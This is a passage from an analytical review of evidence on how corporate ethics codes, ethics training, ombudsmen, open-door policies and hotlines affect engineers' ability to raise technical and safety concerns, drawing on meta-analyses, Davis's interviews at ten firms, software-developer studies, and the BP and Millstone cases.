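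d = (M₁ − M₂) / s,

where M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores and s is the standard deviation of individual scores. If d is 0.2, the average person with a code does better than about 58% of people without one.

Schell-Busey's (2009) doctoral dissertation in criminology, *The Deterrent Effects of Ethics Codes for Corporate Crime*, pooled 36 studies of codes and the support for them. People with a code did better on ethical judgements (d = 0.19), on what they said they would do (0.28) and on behaviour (0.20). Across ten studies of the conduct of whole companies, the effect was 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.31), or 0.13 without one outlier, the 2001 survey *Ethical codes of conduct and organizational context*. All of these effects are small but positive and statistically significant.

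The outcome was self-reported in 86.5% of the studies, and only about 5% used official data, so some of the evidence on behaviour shows only what people said they did. Just over a quarter of the studies assigned people to a code at random. The three randomised studies of behaviour had an average effect of 0.12, which is not distinguishable from zero, against 0.23 for the five others. The gap may be due to chance, but a gap like this would also appear if better firms were more likely to have codes. For judgements, the average effect was larger in the randomised studies (0.49) than in the rest (0.08). Giving people a code seems to change their judgements of what is right more than their behaviour.

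Support from top management had a larger effect than codes themselves. Across five studies, its correlation with better company conduct was 0.23, equivalent to a d of nearly 0.5. For enforcement, the correlation was 0.14, based on only two studies. Both correlations depend heavily on employees' ratings of their own employers, so the doubts about Kaptein's management scale apply to them too.

Few of the people in these studies were engineers. Marketing and sales was the largest occupational group in Schell-Busey's collection and the main group in a quarter of the studies. About a tenth mainly covered people in computing, and engineering had no category of its own, though a third gave no occupation. In Kaptein's survey, 3% of respondents, about 70 people, worked in research and development, and some engineers were no doubt among those in manufacturing and operations. The studies mostly cover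 misconduct such as bribery, false advertising and theft, so they provide little evidence about technical disagreements.

Carson, Baetz and McGill (2008), in *Codes of Conduct in the Private Sector*, summarise two older studies of industries that employ many engineers. Montoya and Richard (1994) interviewed people at ten energy companies and ten healthcare organisations in the American south-west, and found that codes did little to regulate behaviour in either industry. The organisations had not made the purpose of their codes clear, and the staff in charge of the codes gave them low priority. Kurland (1993) examined the ethics programmes that American defence contractors set up on the recommendation of the Packard Commission, a presidential inquiry into defence purchasing, and judged the industry's self-regulation ineffective because the contractors had no uniform standards and little accountability.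 Both studies fit Kaptein's result that a code does little by itself, but neither followed a technical decision from start to finish.

### Ethics training

Most evaluations of ethics training test what people know or think at the end of a course. *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Business Ethics Instruction* (Waples, Antes and colleagues, 2009) pooled 38 results from 25 evaluations with 6,791 participants. Of these results, 24 came from students and 13 from working people. The average effect was 0.29, but it varied greatly with the outcome measured.

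| Outcome | Type | Results pooled | Average d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral reasoning | Reasoning skill | 10 | 0.76 |
| Perception of other people's ethics | Attitude | 5 | 0.37 |
| Judgement of whether an act is ethical | Attitude | 9 | 0.24 |
| Awareness of ethical issues | Knowledge | 2 | 0.24 |
| Perception of one's own ethics | Attitude | 8 | 0.17 |
| Choice of the ethical action | Predicted conduct | 2 | −0.86 |

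Training improved moral reasoning the most. Researchers often measure moral reasoning with the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire about how people weigh the considerations in a dilemma. Only the last row is about conduct, and there Waples and colleagues coded the actions that people predicted, not what they did at work. Its large negative number comes from two results with 251 participants in all, so it is not a reason to think that training makes people behave worse. But this leaves no good evidence that training improves behaviour, and none of the six outcomes is a technical decision.

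How long the gains last is almost as unclear. Evaluations that tested people before and after a course, with a control group, had an average effect of 0.55. A group of other designs, including the studies that followed people for longer, averaged 0.03. The gains may fade, but the lower average isn't enough to show this because the second group combines several kinds of study.

The details are discouraging for the training that companies most often provide. Voluntary courses had twice the effect of compulsory ones (0.57 against 0.28), and courses given for compliance averaged 0.12, though that average comes from only two results covering 64 people. The FAR clause requires contractors to provide this kind of training. Three workshops and seminars outside universities had a much larger effect (1.66), but volunteers may have been readier to learn in the first place, and the three evaluations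 covered only 287 people.

Research on courses for scientists has reached similar conclusions. Antes, Murphy and colleagues (2009), in *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences*, pooled 26 programme evaluations and found a modest overall benefit. According to *Modalities for teaching responsible and ethical conduct of research online*, a later paper on workshops for undergraduates, most studies in science, engineering and the corporate sector found the effect of ethics training to be "modest at best", although recent reviews suggest that programmes are improving. It adds that many evaluations omit details of their methods needed for meta-analysis. *How Do We Know What Works?*, by Steele, Mulhearn and colleagues, reviews how researchers evaluate ethics training because recent meta-analyses have found a positive effect on average but wide variation between programmes.

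An average across all learning outcomes is of limited use to an employer, because a course that teaches the rules well may not improve conduct. For this reason, *Effective strategies for research integrity training*, which analysed 75 effects from 30 studies of research training, concluded that researchers should examine each outcome separately.

Training can also have unwanted effects. *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers' use of questionable research practices* describes an intervention that did not work as intended and seemed, if anything, to encourage participants to rationalise. It also cites research in which training left people overconfident about their ability to handle ethical problems. An overconfident engineer may be less inclined to ask an ombudsman or a colleague for a second opinion. The paper suggests that reforming researchers' workplaces may do more than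 reforming individual researchers. Kaptein's figures on management imply something similar for companies.

### What engineers report

A few surveys cover engineers specifically. In 2009 the Institution of Professional Engineers New Zealand added two questions about engineering management to its annual salary survey, and 2,276 members (38%) replied. Pons analysed the answers in *Proximating Ethics*. In one question, members chose which of 33 topics, from marketing to risk management, universities should teach undergraduates. Ethics tied for third with project costing, behind communication and project planning.

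Chartered engineers, senior members and the self-employed were more likely than others to choose ethics. Manufacturing and production engineers were the least likely, with support of 25% or less. Pons wonders whether they think of ethics in more applied terms, such as product quality. Support was lower among engineers a few years out of university than among new graduates, and matched the graduates' level again only among those with about eight years in the profession. Pons suggests that employers do too little to show young engineers how ethics applies to their work. But the dip is statistically weak, and a survey taken once compares different people at different ages, so it can't show that anyone's view changed.

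Pons asked chartered engineers what students should learn, not what they had done themselves, so their answers can't support the conclusion that they are "extraordinarily mindful" of their duty to behave ethically. A manager who had overruled a safety objection could still tick "ethics". Pons's review of the teaching literature is better supported. It found that almost all the papers advocate a particular method without measuring whether it works, and that control groups are rare.

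In *Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024), Erin Cech and Cindy Finelli analysed a representative survey of practising engineers in the United States. Engineers who had received training in their responsibility for public welfare during engineering classes were more likely than others to understand that responsibility, to have noticed ethical issues at work, and to have taken action over an issue that concerned them. Training elsewhere, including at work and in professional societies, had comparatively little impact. In an interview for the University of Michigan's *Educating people first engineers* (2024), Cech described formal engineering courses as the only setting with a robust link to these outcomes.

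This is the closest the survey evidence comes to engineers' conduct, and the result is awkward for employers because workplace training is the kind they control. But there are other possible explanations. Engineers who already cared about public welfare may have chosen the courses that covered it, or may remember them better. Trained engineers also notice more issues, so they could have acted more often without being any readier to speak up about a given problem. To separate noticing more issues from being readier to speak up, a researcher would have to compare engineers who had noticed the same kind of issue. An engineer who takes action has also completed only the first two steps in the chain from concern to decision.

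A smaller pilot study, *Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (Finelli, Goldenkoff and Davis, 2022), more directly addresses that willingness to speak. The researchers gave each of 120 employed engineers one of four ethical dilemmas, chosen at random. Those who had received public welfare training as undergraduates felt better prepared for such issues. They were less likely to say that they would be uncomfortable reporting the problem, or that colleagues might respect them less for it. The researchers did not randomise the training, so the same doubt about who chooses such courses applies.

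If the training does have this effect, it would improve the use of channels for raising concerns by making engineers less afraid of what colleagues will think. Many engineers would miss this benefit, since nearly a third of those in Cech and Finelli's survey said they had never been trained in their responsibilities to the public.

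## Interviews inside engineering firms

A survey can show that an engineer acted on a concern, but seldom what happened to it afterward. Davis (1998), in *Thinking Like an Engineer*, looked into this by interviewing engineers and managers at ten companies, in a study first published as a journal article a year earlier. While investigating the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman had found that engineers who worked on the shuttle's engines put the chance of an engine failure on any flight at about 1 in 200, but their manager put it at 1 in 100,000. This led Davis to ask whether such gaps open in ordinary companies and how to close them. Writers on business ethics had recommended codes, ethics training and ombudsmen for this, so his team also looked at whether these played any part in everyday technical decisions.

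### The ten companies

Nine of the companies were manufacturers and one was a construction firm. The smallest had four engineers and the largest more than ten thousand. Davis's team approached only companies where one of its members had a contact, mostly around Chicago, and Davis accepts that this selection may have favoured "good companies". All ten agreed to take part after seeing the questions, though he had expected companies without a clear conscience to refuse. Each company then picked the interviewees, apparently often by asking for volunteers.

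The team interviewed 60 engineers and managers, 59 of them men. All but three of the managers had trained or worked as engineers. The interviews lasted about ninety minutes and took place at work, on company time. Usually one interviewer asked the questions while another took notes.

The interviewers used separate questionnaires for engineers and managers. Both covered how the company made engineering decisions, whether it had a code of ethics, on which issues an engineer's judgement should be final, and whether people withheld information from each other. The engineers' version also included questions about what they would do if they thought the company was sacrificing safety or quality, whether it had an open-door policy, and whether anyone used that policy to appeal technical decisions. Neither questionnaire mentioned ombudsmen, ethics training or professional codes, so interviewees who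 didn't bring these up may simply not have been asked about them.

### How technical disagreements ended

Davis sorted the companies by what they put first once a product was safe. The four *engineer-oriented* companies put quality first, and their staff took pride in turning down orders that would push a product beyond its rated limits. The six *customer-oriented* companies put customer satisfaction first. If a batch missed its specification, a manager there might call the customer and ask whether to ship it anyway. Davis added a third type, the *finance-oriented* company, based on what interviewees said about former employers. These companies put financial figures first, and one manager remembered a request to adjust test results so that a product would appear to meet the customer's specification.

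The companies reminded Davis more of a university department than of the army he had expected, with engineers supplying facts and managers giving orders. An engineer's recommendation was often effectively the decision. Managers stepped in mainly over cost, schedule or a customer's wishes, and they usually explained their reasons and tried to win the engineer's agreement. Many engineers at the customer-oriented companies said they should have the last word on safety, and managers there agreed.

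Davis does not count how often managers overruled engineers. One engineer said it had never happened to him, and one manager said he had always reached agreement with his engineers. These answers are hard to interpret because an engineer who gives way after hearing about the schedule can also be said to have reached agreement. Many of the interviewees who began by saying that managers decide went on to describe a search for consensus, and in some of these cases managers may have politely overruled their engineers.

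In the fullest example, a maker of pleasure-boat motors asked an engineer-oriented company for a cheaper part that would wear out quickly if the motor ran at full power for long. The engineer in charge recommended refusing, because company policy was to make parts that outlast the engine. After much argument up and down the ordinary chain of command, the engineer's superior approved the part, reasoning that pleasure boats never run at full power for long and that a failure would not be dangerous. The customer had to accept legal responsibility. A few years later a new owner put the motors into towboats, where the part failed after a few hundred hours. Managers and engineers in several departments told the story as a mistake the company should not repeat.

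Davis traces the search for consensus to a shared belief that technical disagreements are about facts. On this view, if competent people with the same information still disagree, they need more information, and except in an emergency they should postpone the decision and run another test. This is sensible when there is time for another test, but Thiokol's engineers did not have that time.

### Codes and training

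Some interviewees at four of the six customer-oriented companies said their company had a code of ethics. Most of them were managers, and managers at the same company disagreed about what the code contained. One described a business code that covered gifts but would not help an engineer whose boss ordered a change to test results. Another expected the legal department to give a lecture on the code the next day, but said the code did not affect engineering work, where the book of specifications mattered. Most engineers said their company had no code, or that there might be one somewhere. Few engineers knew of the codes, so the codes failed at the first step from concern to decision. An engineer who did find one would have learned little from it about a technical problem.

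Davis found no company with a code suited to engineers. Training in codes that ignored engineering could hardly have affected engineering decisions, so he draws no conclusion about ethics training in general.

No interviewee mentioned a professional code as a guide to decisions, and as far as Davis could tell, no company had ever circulated one. This is a problem for his theory that such a code is an agreement among engineers. He can reply that engineers absorb the agreement without reading it, which would fit their shared expectation of having the last word on safety. One engineer credited his professional training for his attitude to safety and quality, but added that it was the company's attitude too. Most interviewees who could explain the emphasis on safety and quality attributed it to company norms and specifications. If they were right, engineers' good conduct depends heavily on their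 employer and could be lost under a different one.

### Open doors and the complaints box

The smallest companies did not need an open-door policy. One engineer said he walked into the president's office every day, though people at these companies could not recall taking a technical question to top management. Some larger companies had a formal policy, which staff used mainly for personnel matters. A manager at one customer-oriented company said no one had ever used its policy for an engineering question.

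Davis found "something like a formal ombudsman" at one company. Staff could put a complaint form in a box, and someone took the forms to the general manager's office every day. The person the complaint was about then had a fixed number of days to respond. This was closer to a simple technical dissent procedure than to a neutral, confidential ombudsman, so the study provides almost no evidence about real ombudsmen. A group leader could remember one engineer using the box. The engineer blamed a product's poor test performance on a screw that nobody had fully tightened, and thought the group leader had been slow to act on his recommendation. The form forced a reply, but Davis does not report whether the engineer was right.

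Davis suggests that technical appeals were rare because engineers and managers expect to agree on technical questions, so an appeal implies that the manager's technical judgement is poor. He doubts that fear of retaliation was the main reason, although one manager said that a few colleagues would punish an engineer for going over their heads. Few engineers expressed any fear of retaliation, and staff did appeal on personnel matters, where retaliation seems at least as likely.

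But this could also be a reason to be afraid, because a manager may resent an attack on his competence more than a complaint about pay. The interviews were also unlikely to reveal fear, because the companies chose the interviewees, who spoke on company premises.

### What engineers used instead

When engineers and managers could not agree, they usually brought other people in. They might go together to the next level of management, or find a colleague who knew the problem. One engineer would restate his concern in a note to his boss and copy many others, including his boss's counterpart in the next department. Nobody knew where the practice had come from. Unlike using an open-door policy, bringing others in did not offend anyone, perhaps because managers did it too when they could not persuade an engineer.

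Several companies also had independent technical reviews. The most thorough was Amoco Chemical's hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Experienced engineers who had no part in the design examined every aspect of a proposed installation, usually for one to four months, and might make several hundred recommendations. A second team, with only one member from the first, had to answer each recommendation in writing and justify any rejection. Amoco usually adopted nearly all of them. The method worked less well for plants already in operation, because the recommendations went to a busy engineer who also had many ordinary work orders to handle.

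A review like this has an advantage over any channel for raising concerns because it does not depend on an engineer's willingness to object. The reviewers' job is to find faults, and nobody has to go over a manager's head. However, Davis's only evidence that HAZOP improves decisions comes from Amoco's own staff, and he has no comparison with similar plants that did not use it.

### Company B

Davis found a gap between managers and engineers, like the one Feynman had described, at a customer-oriented manufacturer he calls Company B. The managers all said they did not withhold technical information from engineers, but almost all the engineers said managers did. Senior managers also gave engineers detailed designs to carry out. One engineer described a seal that a manager insisted ought to work. When it leaked, the question changed from whether it worked to how much leakage was acceptable.

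The company was staking much of its future on a new technology. Engineers often brought up the risks, but experienced managers never mentioned the project, and one denied that the company took any risks. To encourage creativity, management hired a motivational consultant, whose sessions made engineers feel out of step when they reported that something would not work. The risk was financial, and no lives were at stake. Davis does not say how the project turned out.

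Company B had no open-door policy, ombudsman or other formal appeal. The small companies and at least one engineer-oriented company did well without formal appeals, so Company B's case is weak evidence for having them. An open-door policy might not have helped Company B's engineers anyway, because they would have been appealing to the managers who were sending down the designs.

### Davis's recommendations and the doubts about them

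Most of Davis's nine recommendations are about everyday working relations. He advises companies to make the distinction between engineers and managers less sharp, for example by letting engineers rise in rank without becoming managers. He also advises them to welcome bad news, have senior managers talk to small groups of engineers to check for trouble, adopt independent reviews like HAZOP, and keep a record of failures where engineers will see it. He says engineering schools should teach more about costs and train students to argue for their recommendations.

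Davis advises companies not to expect a general code of ethics to have much effect on engineering decisions, and to write safety and quality into technical specifications instead. He adds that training in a professional code may help, but none of the companies he studied had tried it. He also advises companies to consider an open-door policy, an ombudsman or another formal appeal process, since these seem to help technical information flow more freely even if few engineers use them for technical disputes.

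His interviews don't support that last claim. Customer-oriented companies were more likely than engineer-oriented ones to have formal devices, but were somewhat less open with technical information. The devices may not have caused this, since companies with worse communication have more reason to adopt them, but the comparison doesn't suggest that they helped.

The choice of companies probably made the general picture too favourable. In *Moral Mazes*, an earlier study of corporate managers, the sociologist Robert Jackall described a largely amoral world in which pleasing the boss was all that counted. Davis suggests that Jackall may have studied worse companies, or more senior managers. One group leader supported the second explanation, saying that managers' engineering values become corrupted as they rise, but could not think of an example. Davis's interviewees did not mention hotlines,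 so the study can't show whether engineers would take a technical objection to one.

Sixty interviews could also easily miss a device that is rarely used but valuable. If ten of a company's 1,000 engineers used the open door to change a technical decision over ten years, a random sample of six engineers would have only a 6% chance of including any of them. Davis interviewed about six people per company. But the towboat story had spread through several departments, so interviewees would probably have heard of any dramatic success.

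*Ethical challenges in a technological environment* (1999), a reply to Davis that draws on a case study of an airline, raises a different objection. It argues that engineers and managers can be short-sighted about safety together, and that good communication between them does not help when this happens. Nobody objects, so channels for raising concerns go unused. The reply also argues that organisations always compromise safety to some extent, and that the real discussion is about how to negotiate the risks. Engineers may have the last word on safety, but in the towboat case the superior had first decided that no safety issue existed.

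### Software developers

More recent interviews, mostly with software developers, describe much less consensus. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns over software they were asked to work on, and interviewed 21 of them. They recruited through social media, programming sites and a developer meetup, which attracted people who had such concerns. Because Davis's method favoured contented companies and this one favoured discontented engineers, neither study shows how often managers dismiss a concern.

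Widder and colleagues found that the outcome depended on how much of the organisation's business a concern called into question. For example, after several widely publicised crane accidents, one engineer reported an apparent error in software that simulated construction cranes. His colleagues investigated at once and traced it to faulty data entry. On another job he had to round off the map coordinates of houses, which would have wrongly denied some owners flood insurance. He suggested flagging houses near the boundary for a further check. The client said she did not care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

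Davis's consensus depends on both sides wanting the same thing and disagreeing about the facts, as they did over the crane error. In the insurance case, more testing could not have settled the matter because the client did not want the more accurate answer. Many of the concerns in the newer study also involved conflicting goals. The most common, which 17 people raised, was about military uses of their work, and some people objected to their company's whole business.

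The developers were most successful when they presented a concern as a business problem. A machine-learning researcher who worried about surveillance persuaded managers to drop a system for identifying faces in favour of one that checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that the team was too small for face identification, the harder task. Managers in Davis's companies had likewise wanted engineers to consider costs and customers.

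Formal measures play as small a part here as in Davis's study. One interviewee quoted the organisation's code of ethics while urging senior managers to investigate or halt a project, and also described a director warning that their career in the aid sector was "pretty much over". One survey respondent said that an open-door policy, with easy access to executives, made it easier to act, but that hints from higher up that ethics discussions were a waste of time made it harder.

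Fear is much more prominent in these interviews than in Davis's. Developers mentioned dependants, debts and work visas that could force them to leave the country if they did not quickly find another job. Some found it harder to raise a concern with a friendly boss than with a distant one, which suggests that the informal relations Davis admired can also discourage people from raising concerns.

Fear does not keep most developers silent, though. *Who Speaks for Ethics* (2025) surveyed software practitioners, 123 of whom said their software had ethical issues. Only 19% of those who answered the question said they rarely or never gave their views on such issues to more senior colleagues. Yet 25% felt they could rarely or never intervene, and only 61% felt their opinions were valued. Concerns seem to fail more often after developers raise them than because nobody raises them.

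There is less evidence about AI teams. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, reports that they have some authority to intervene in the systems they work on but often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. This agrees with Davis's finding that engineers decide more than an organisation chart suggests. The study also points to a limit on every channel for raising concerns, since developers cannot object to an ethical decision they do not notice.

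Other decisions come from company leaders. Miklian and Hoelscher (2025), in *A New Digital Divide*, surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley, and 81% said that the chief executive's or founder's personal beliefs influenced their products a fair amount or a great deal. An open-door policy does little for an engineer who objects to such a belief if the person hearing the objection is the one who holds it. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), 74% of the same developers said they would build a feature that restricted certain freedoms, although over half had regretted a project's social impact.

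Many of the developers Widder and colleagues studied were left with the choice to refuse or leave. Some resignations led a client to cancel the project, while in other cases the company hired a replacement and carried on. One respondent's employer had made refusal easier with a rule that nobody had to work on software for military use. Such a rule protects the engineer but does not change the decision to build the software. Another respondent, who had moved to a different project, said, "I didn't kill the project, but I also didn't contribute to it."

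## Records of open doors, ombudsmen and hotlines

Davis found only one company with anything like an ombudsman, so his interviews can't show what happens to a concern after someone takes it to an ombudsman. A few engineering companies have published figures on their reporting channels, or have had to give them to a regulator or to Congress. Hotline suppliers log every report, but an open-door conversation leaves no record unless the manager writes something down. Many of the figures on ombudsman offices come from people who run or promote them and have an interest in the offices looking useful.

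### A concern's path through an ombudsman's office

United Technologies, an American maker of jet engines, helicopters and lifts, started its ombudsman programme in 1986, when allegations of fraud were damaging US defence contractors. Workforce, a magazine for personnel managers, reported in 2004 that the programme was open to 203,000 employees, as well as suppliers and customers, and had a staff of four and nearly 200 part-time or local administrators.

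People could raise concerns in person, by telephone, in writing or online. One employee who suspected her boss of theft called herself Snow White. Nobody else in her department could have known about the theft, so any ordinary investigation would have exposed her. She refused to give details until George Wratney, the ombudsman, found a way to protect her. He acted as go-between while she and an internal auditor agreed on how to investigate. Wratney left the investigation itself to the auditors.

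In the programme's other cases, staff similarly passed the concern, without the person's name, to whichever manager could deal with it, and made sure a written reply came back. If a question seemed to matter to many employees, staff asked permission to answer it publicly. An ombudsman can also talk through a visitor's options and report recurring problems to senior managers, as Zinsser notes in *Interested in an Ethical Culture?*.

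An engineer with a technical objection would get less from this process than Snow White did. Suppose the engineer thinks the company inspects a turbine part too rarely. The ombudsman can pass on the concern anonymously and insist on a reply, but the reply may come from the manager who set the inspection interval. Unlike a technical dissent procedure, this process doesn't require an independent expert to look at the evidence.

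The ombudsman can't easily take on that role, because the office's confidentiality depends on staying out of decisions. United Technologies went to court six times to keep the programme's records private, and won each time by arguing that the programme only passed on information and investigated nothing. *Professional Support for Safety‐Conscious Whistleblowers*, a 1986 engineering journal article, recommended that companies and engineering societies give ombudsmen a larger role and that separate "courts of professional opinion" make binding decisions on technical matters.

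By 2004 the programme had handled nearly 60,000 cases. According to the company, 41% led to some kind of change and 23% needed none. In the other 36%, management replied that the complaint was wrong or that nothing could be done. These figures are weak evidence about engineering, because "change" includes many kinds of action. For example, one employee in Shanghai suggested using suppliers in other parts of the city so that staff would spend less time in traffic, and the company agreed. Only about 4% of cases concerned possible ethical violations or crimes.

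Zinsser reports that Steve Cordery, a later ombudsman at the company, estimated that the office was responsible for up to 25% of the serious cases in its compliance system. This is compatible with the 4%, because a small share of a large caseload can be a large share of a few serious cases. But Cordery was estimating the value of his own office, 25% was his maximum, and Zinsser is a consultant who promotes such programmes. Compliance cases are also mostly about broken rules, so even an accurate 25% would not show that the office changed a design.

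### BP's ombudsman and the Alaska pipelines

BP's American ombudsman had more power. In 2006 oil leaked twice from BP's pipelines at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, and critics said the company had ignored reports of corrosion. That September BP appointed Stanley Sporkin, a retired federal judge. Beard (2006), in *BP gets an ombudsman*, reported that he would have a staff of two and a 24-hour call centre. Sporkin's office could investigate complaints, which the International Ombuds Association's standards forbid, so it was more like an outside inspector than a neutral adviser. But it could only make recommendations, and BP's managers still made the decisions.

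In February 2010 Sporkin summarised the office's work in a letter that BP needed for a congressional inquiry. For *BP's Ombudsman Gave Congress Wrong Information About Employee Retaliation*, Leopold obtained the letter and asked employees about it. The main success Sporkin reported involved a high-pressure gas line near workers' housing. BP had put off inspecting the line with a "smart pig", a device that detects corrosion. After the ombudsman intervened in 2008, BP tested the line by other methods and repaired several weak areas, then sent the pig through in 2009. This is the clearest case in these records of a concern channel changing an engineering decision.

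BP took much longer to act than the letter suggested. Paul Flaherty, an outside investigator who took confidential concerns from BP's Alaska workers, told Leopold that Stuart Sneed, a contract inspector, had raised the problem in late 2005. Flaherty found that corrosion inspections supported Sneed, and BP's Alaska managers promised to act. By the spring of 2008 they had made little progress. Flaherty took the matter to Sporkin, and Sporkin's involvement finally made Robert Malone, a senior BP executive, take it seriously.

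The evidence of corrosion had existed for over two years, so the ombudsman contributed by getting it to someone with enough authority. Flaherty worked with Sporkin's office and is not a neutral witness to its value, but he disputed other parts of Sporkin's account. Sneed's employer, the contractor Acuren, fired him in 2007, before BP acted, and he later lost a legal case against it. Flaherty believed that Acuren had retaliated against Sneed for raising safety issues, and worried that this would discourage other workers.

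In a second case, the ombudsman noticed a pattern of complaints from several employees and contractors that BP's planned budget cuts for 2010 could make its Alaskan facilities unsafe. Sporkin's office asked how managers had set the budget, and BP then reviewed it facility by facility. Sporkin wrote that BP had increased funding for some projects as a result. More than a dozen employees and senior officials told Leopold that this was untrue, and the published evidence doesn't show who was right.

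A letter from the BP Office of the Ombudsman (2010) to Kenneth Abbott, a contractor on BP's Atlantis project in the Gulf of Mexico, shows the office's limits most clearly. Abbott had complained about the state of the project's engineering drawings. The deputy ombudsman, Billie Garde, confirmed his claim that the project had not followed its own execution plan, and wrote that BP had dealt with this in a document recording the change. Other people had raised the problem with the drawings before and after Abbott, and she told him that his complaint "did not result in any change to the schedule" for fixing them. The office had not done a full audit of the drawings, and BP had not yet told the office the results of its recommendations about contractors. The letter gives only the office's side of a dispute with Abbott.

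A complaint to the office could also prompt an inquiry elsewhere. A senior employee of Alyeska, the company that runs the trans-Alaska oil pipeline, wrote to the office anonymously to warn of a catastrophic spill. According to Truthout's *BP Executive Turned Alyeska Pipeline Into Deeply Distressed Company, Confidential Report Says*, Alyeska then hired two lawyers, who investigated for four months and wrote a highly critical report. The inquiry alone counts as success under the looser test of whistleblowing.

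BP had always described the office as temporary. A former official of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told Leopold that BP had tried to replace Sporkin with one of its own employees so that it could control what the government learned. ProPublica's *BP to Shutter the Safety Watchdog Despite Rise in Employee Concerns* reported in 2010 that BP would close the office the following June. The office had received 252 concerns, and the yearly number had risen almost fourfold since it opened. That comparison overstates the growth, because the first year covered only September to December 2006.

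The office was apparently still open after that deadline, in August 2011, when the Ombuds Blog published *Stanley Sporkin Answers Questions About Ombuds* (2011). In 2014 BP settled with the EPA over BP's eligibility for government contracts after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The EPA's *Administrative Agreement* (2014) requires BP to maintain its internal hotline, OpenTalk, or something similar. OpenTalk takes concerns about ethics, compliance and the company's code of conduct, so it is poorly suited to a dispute about how often to inspect a pipe.

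### Millstone

The Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut had a programme for employees' safety concerns long before the programme was effective. According to an investigation by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), one engineer wrote to a manager that the company was not dealing with his concerns about spent fuel, then took them to the programme and to the NRC. Many others did the same. The NRC received an average of 42 allegations a year from Millstone and took this as evidence that the internal programme was failing.

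The plant's owner had also found, in reviews since 1991, that managers failed to fix problems and tended to punish people who raised them, but it never acted effectively on the recommendations. By the end of March 1996 all three reactors had shut down, with design and safety problems. In October the NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company* (1996) barred the owner from restarting any of them until it had a plan for handling staff's concerns and protecting those who raised them, and required it to pay for an independent overseer. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017), the company paid a then-record fine of $2.1 million, and the repairs and lost revenue nearly bankrupted it.

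*Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (Callan, 1998) describes the rebuilt programme. An interviewer recorded each concern and tried to settle it informally. If that failed, staff ranked the concern by its importance to safety, and people with technical or personnel expertise investigated it. The staff grew from three or four to about 25. An employee panel oversaw the programme and surveyed colleagues. After managers wrongly disciplined two contractors in the motor-operated valve department, the company set up a board to review disciplinary action before it took effect.

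The regulator's evaluators read 18 of the programme's case files. They found the investigations unbiased and the remedies appropriate, and verified in two cases that the company had carried out the remedy. The owner reported at the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999) that 89% of staff surveyed would take a concern to their own leaders, and that about 83% of people who had used the programme would use it again. The owner had an incentive to present good figures because it was asking the regulator to lift the order. The independent overseer, Little Harbor Consultants, also judged the programme effective.

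According to figures from the same meeting, staff had filed over 10,000 "condition reports" in each of the previous two years. Anyone at the plant could use these to record a physical fault or a problem with a procedure. The concerns programme received about 14 concerns a month in 1997, so staff reported roughly sixty problems through the ordinary engineering system for each one they took to the programme. A plant manager estimated that 4–5% of condition reports were significant for safety. That is 400 to 500 a year, more than twice the number of concerns of every kind.

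This suggests that engineers' technical worries mostly reach decision-makers through a system where reporting a fault is routine and doesn't require complaining about a manager. Travers (1999), in *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight of Northeast Nuclear Energy Company*, wrote that the issues still coming through the concerns programme were "typically lacking in safety significance". He took this as a sign that the programmes were working, but it may also mean that people used the concerns programme mainly for other things. Either way, the concerns programme is a fallback for when a condition report goes nowhere or its author is afraid to file it.

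The regulator lifted the order in early 1999, after one reactor had restarted, though Travers warned of "some fragility" in the improvements. In 2021 an executive of Millstone's later owner told The Day that the plant still had such a programme, "as every nuclear plant has" (*Millstone's 2020 safety performance reviewed by Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2021). It is hard to say how much the programme contributed to the recovery, because the owner at the time also replaced many managers and repaired the reactors. Millstone differed from BP in the penalty for failure, since its owner could not sell power until the regulator was satisfied.

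### Hotline reports and lawsuits

Records from individual programmes can't show whether companies with busier channels do better than others. Stubben and Welch's hotline data come closer to showing this. U4's anti-corruption guide, *Responses to common challenges encountered when establishing internal whistleblowing mechanisms*, notes that companies with busier hotlines in these data had fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements, as well as fewer and smaller government fines.

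On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Stubben and Welch attribute heavy hotline use to managers who try to get ahead of problems. If they are right, a company without such managers could not expect the same result from buying a hotline. In a 2018 piece for NAVEX Global, which sells hotlines and supplied their data, they describe executives whose goal was to receive no reports. A company can easily reach that goal by not telling its staff about the hotline.

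Even if hotlines prevent lawsuits, they may do so without changing engineering decisions. In Fox's *Report on Whistleblower Reporting*, Welch says that personnel matters were the largest category of reports. A company that deals with harassment early can avoid a lawsuit from the victim, so better handling of personnel complaints could explain the whole reduction in lawsuits.

Lawsuits are also a very insensitive measure of safer design. Suppose that 1,000 companies each face 20 lawsuits over three years, and that each also has a design flaw with a 1% chance of causing an accident and one further lawsuit in that time. If hotlines led every company to correct its flaw, removing 1,000 hazards, there would be about 10 fewer lawsuits out of some 20,000. No statistical study could detect that 0.05% drop. To find out whether hotlines change engineering decisions, researchers would have to count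 changes to designs, tests and maintenance, which the published hotline research does not do.

### Why staff don't walk through the open door

An open-door policy depends on staff believing that it is safe to use. Megan Reitz, a researcher at Oxford's Saïd Business School, told a columnist in The Irish Times that leaders underestimate how hard it is to speak up, and that even friendly bosses may not realise that staff find them unapproachable. "That people have power means they're scary," she said. She and John Higgins have pointed out that the phrase "my door is always open" assumes that staff should come to the manager's territory, that the manager has a door, and that the manager decides when to close it.

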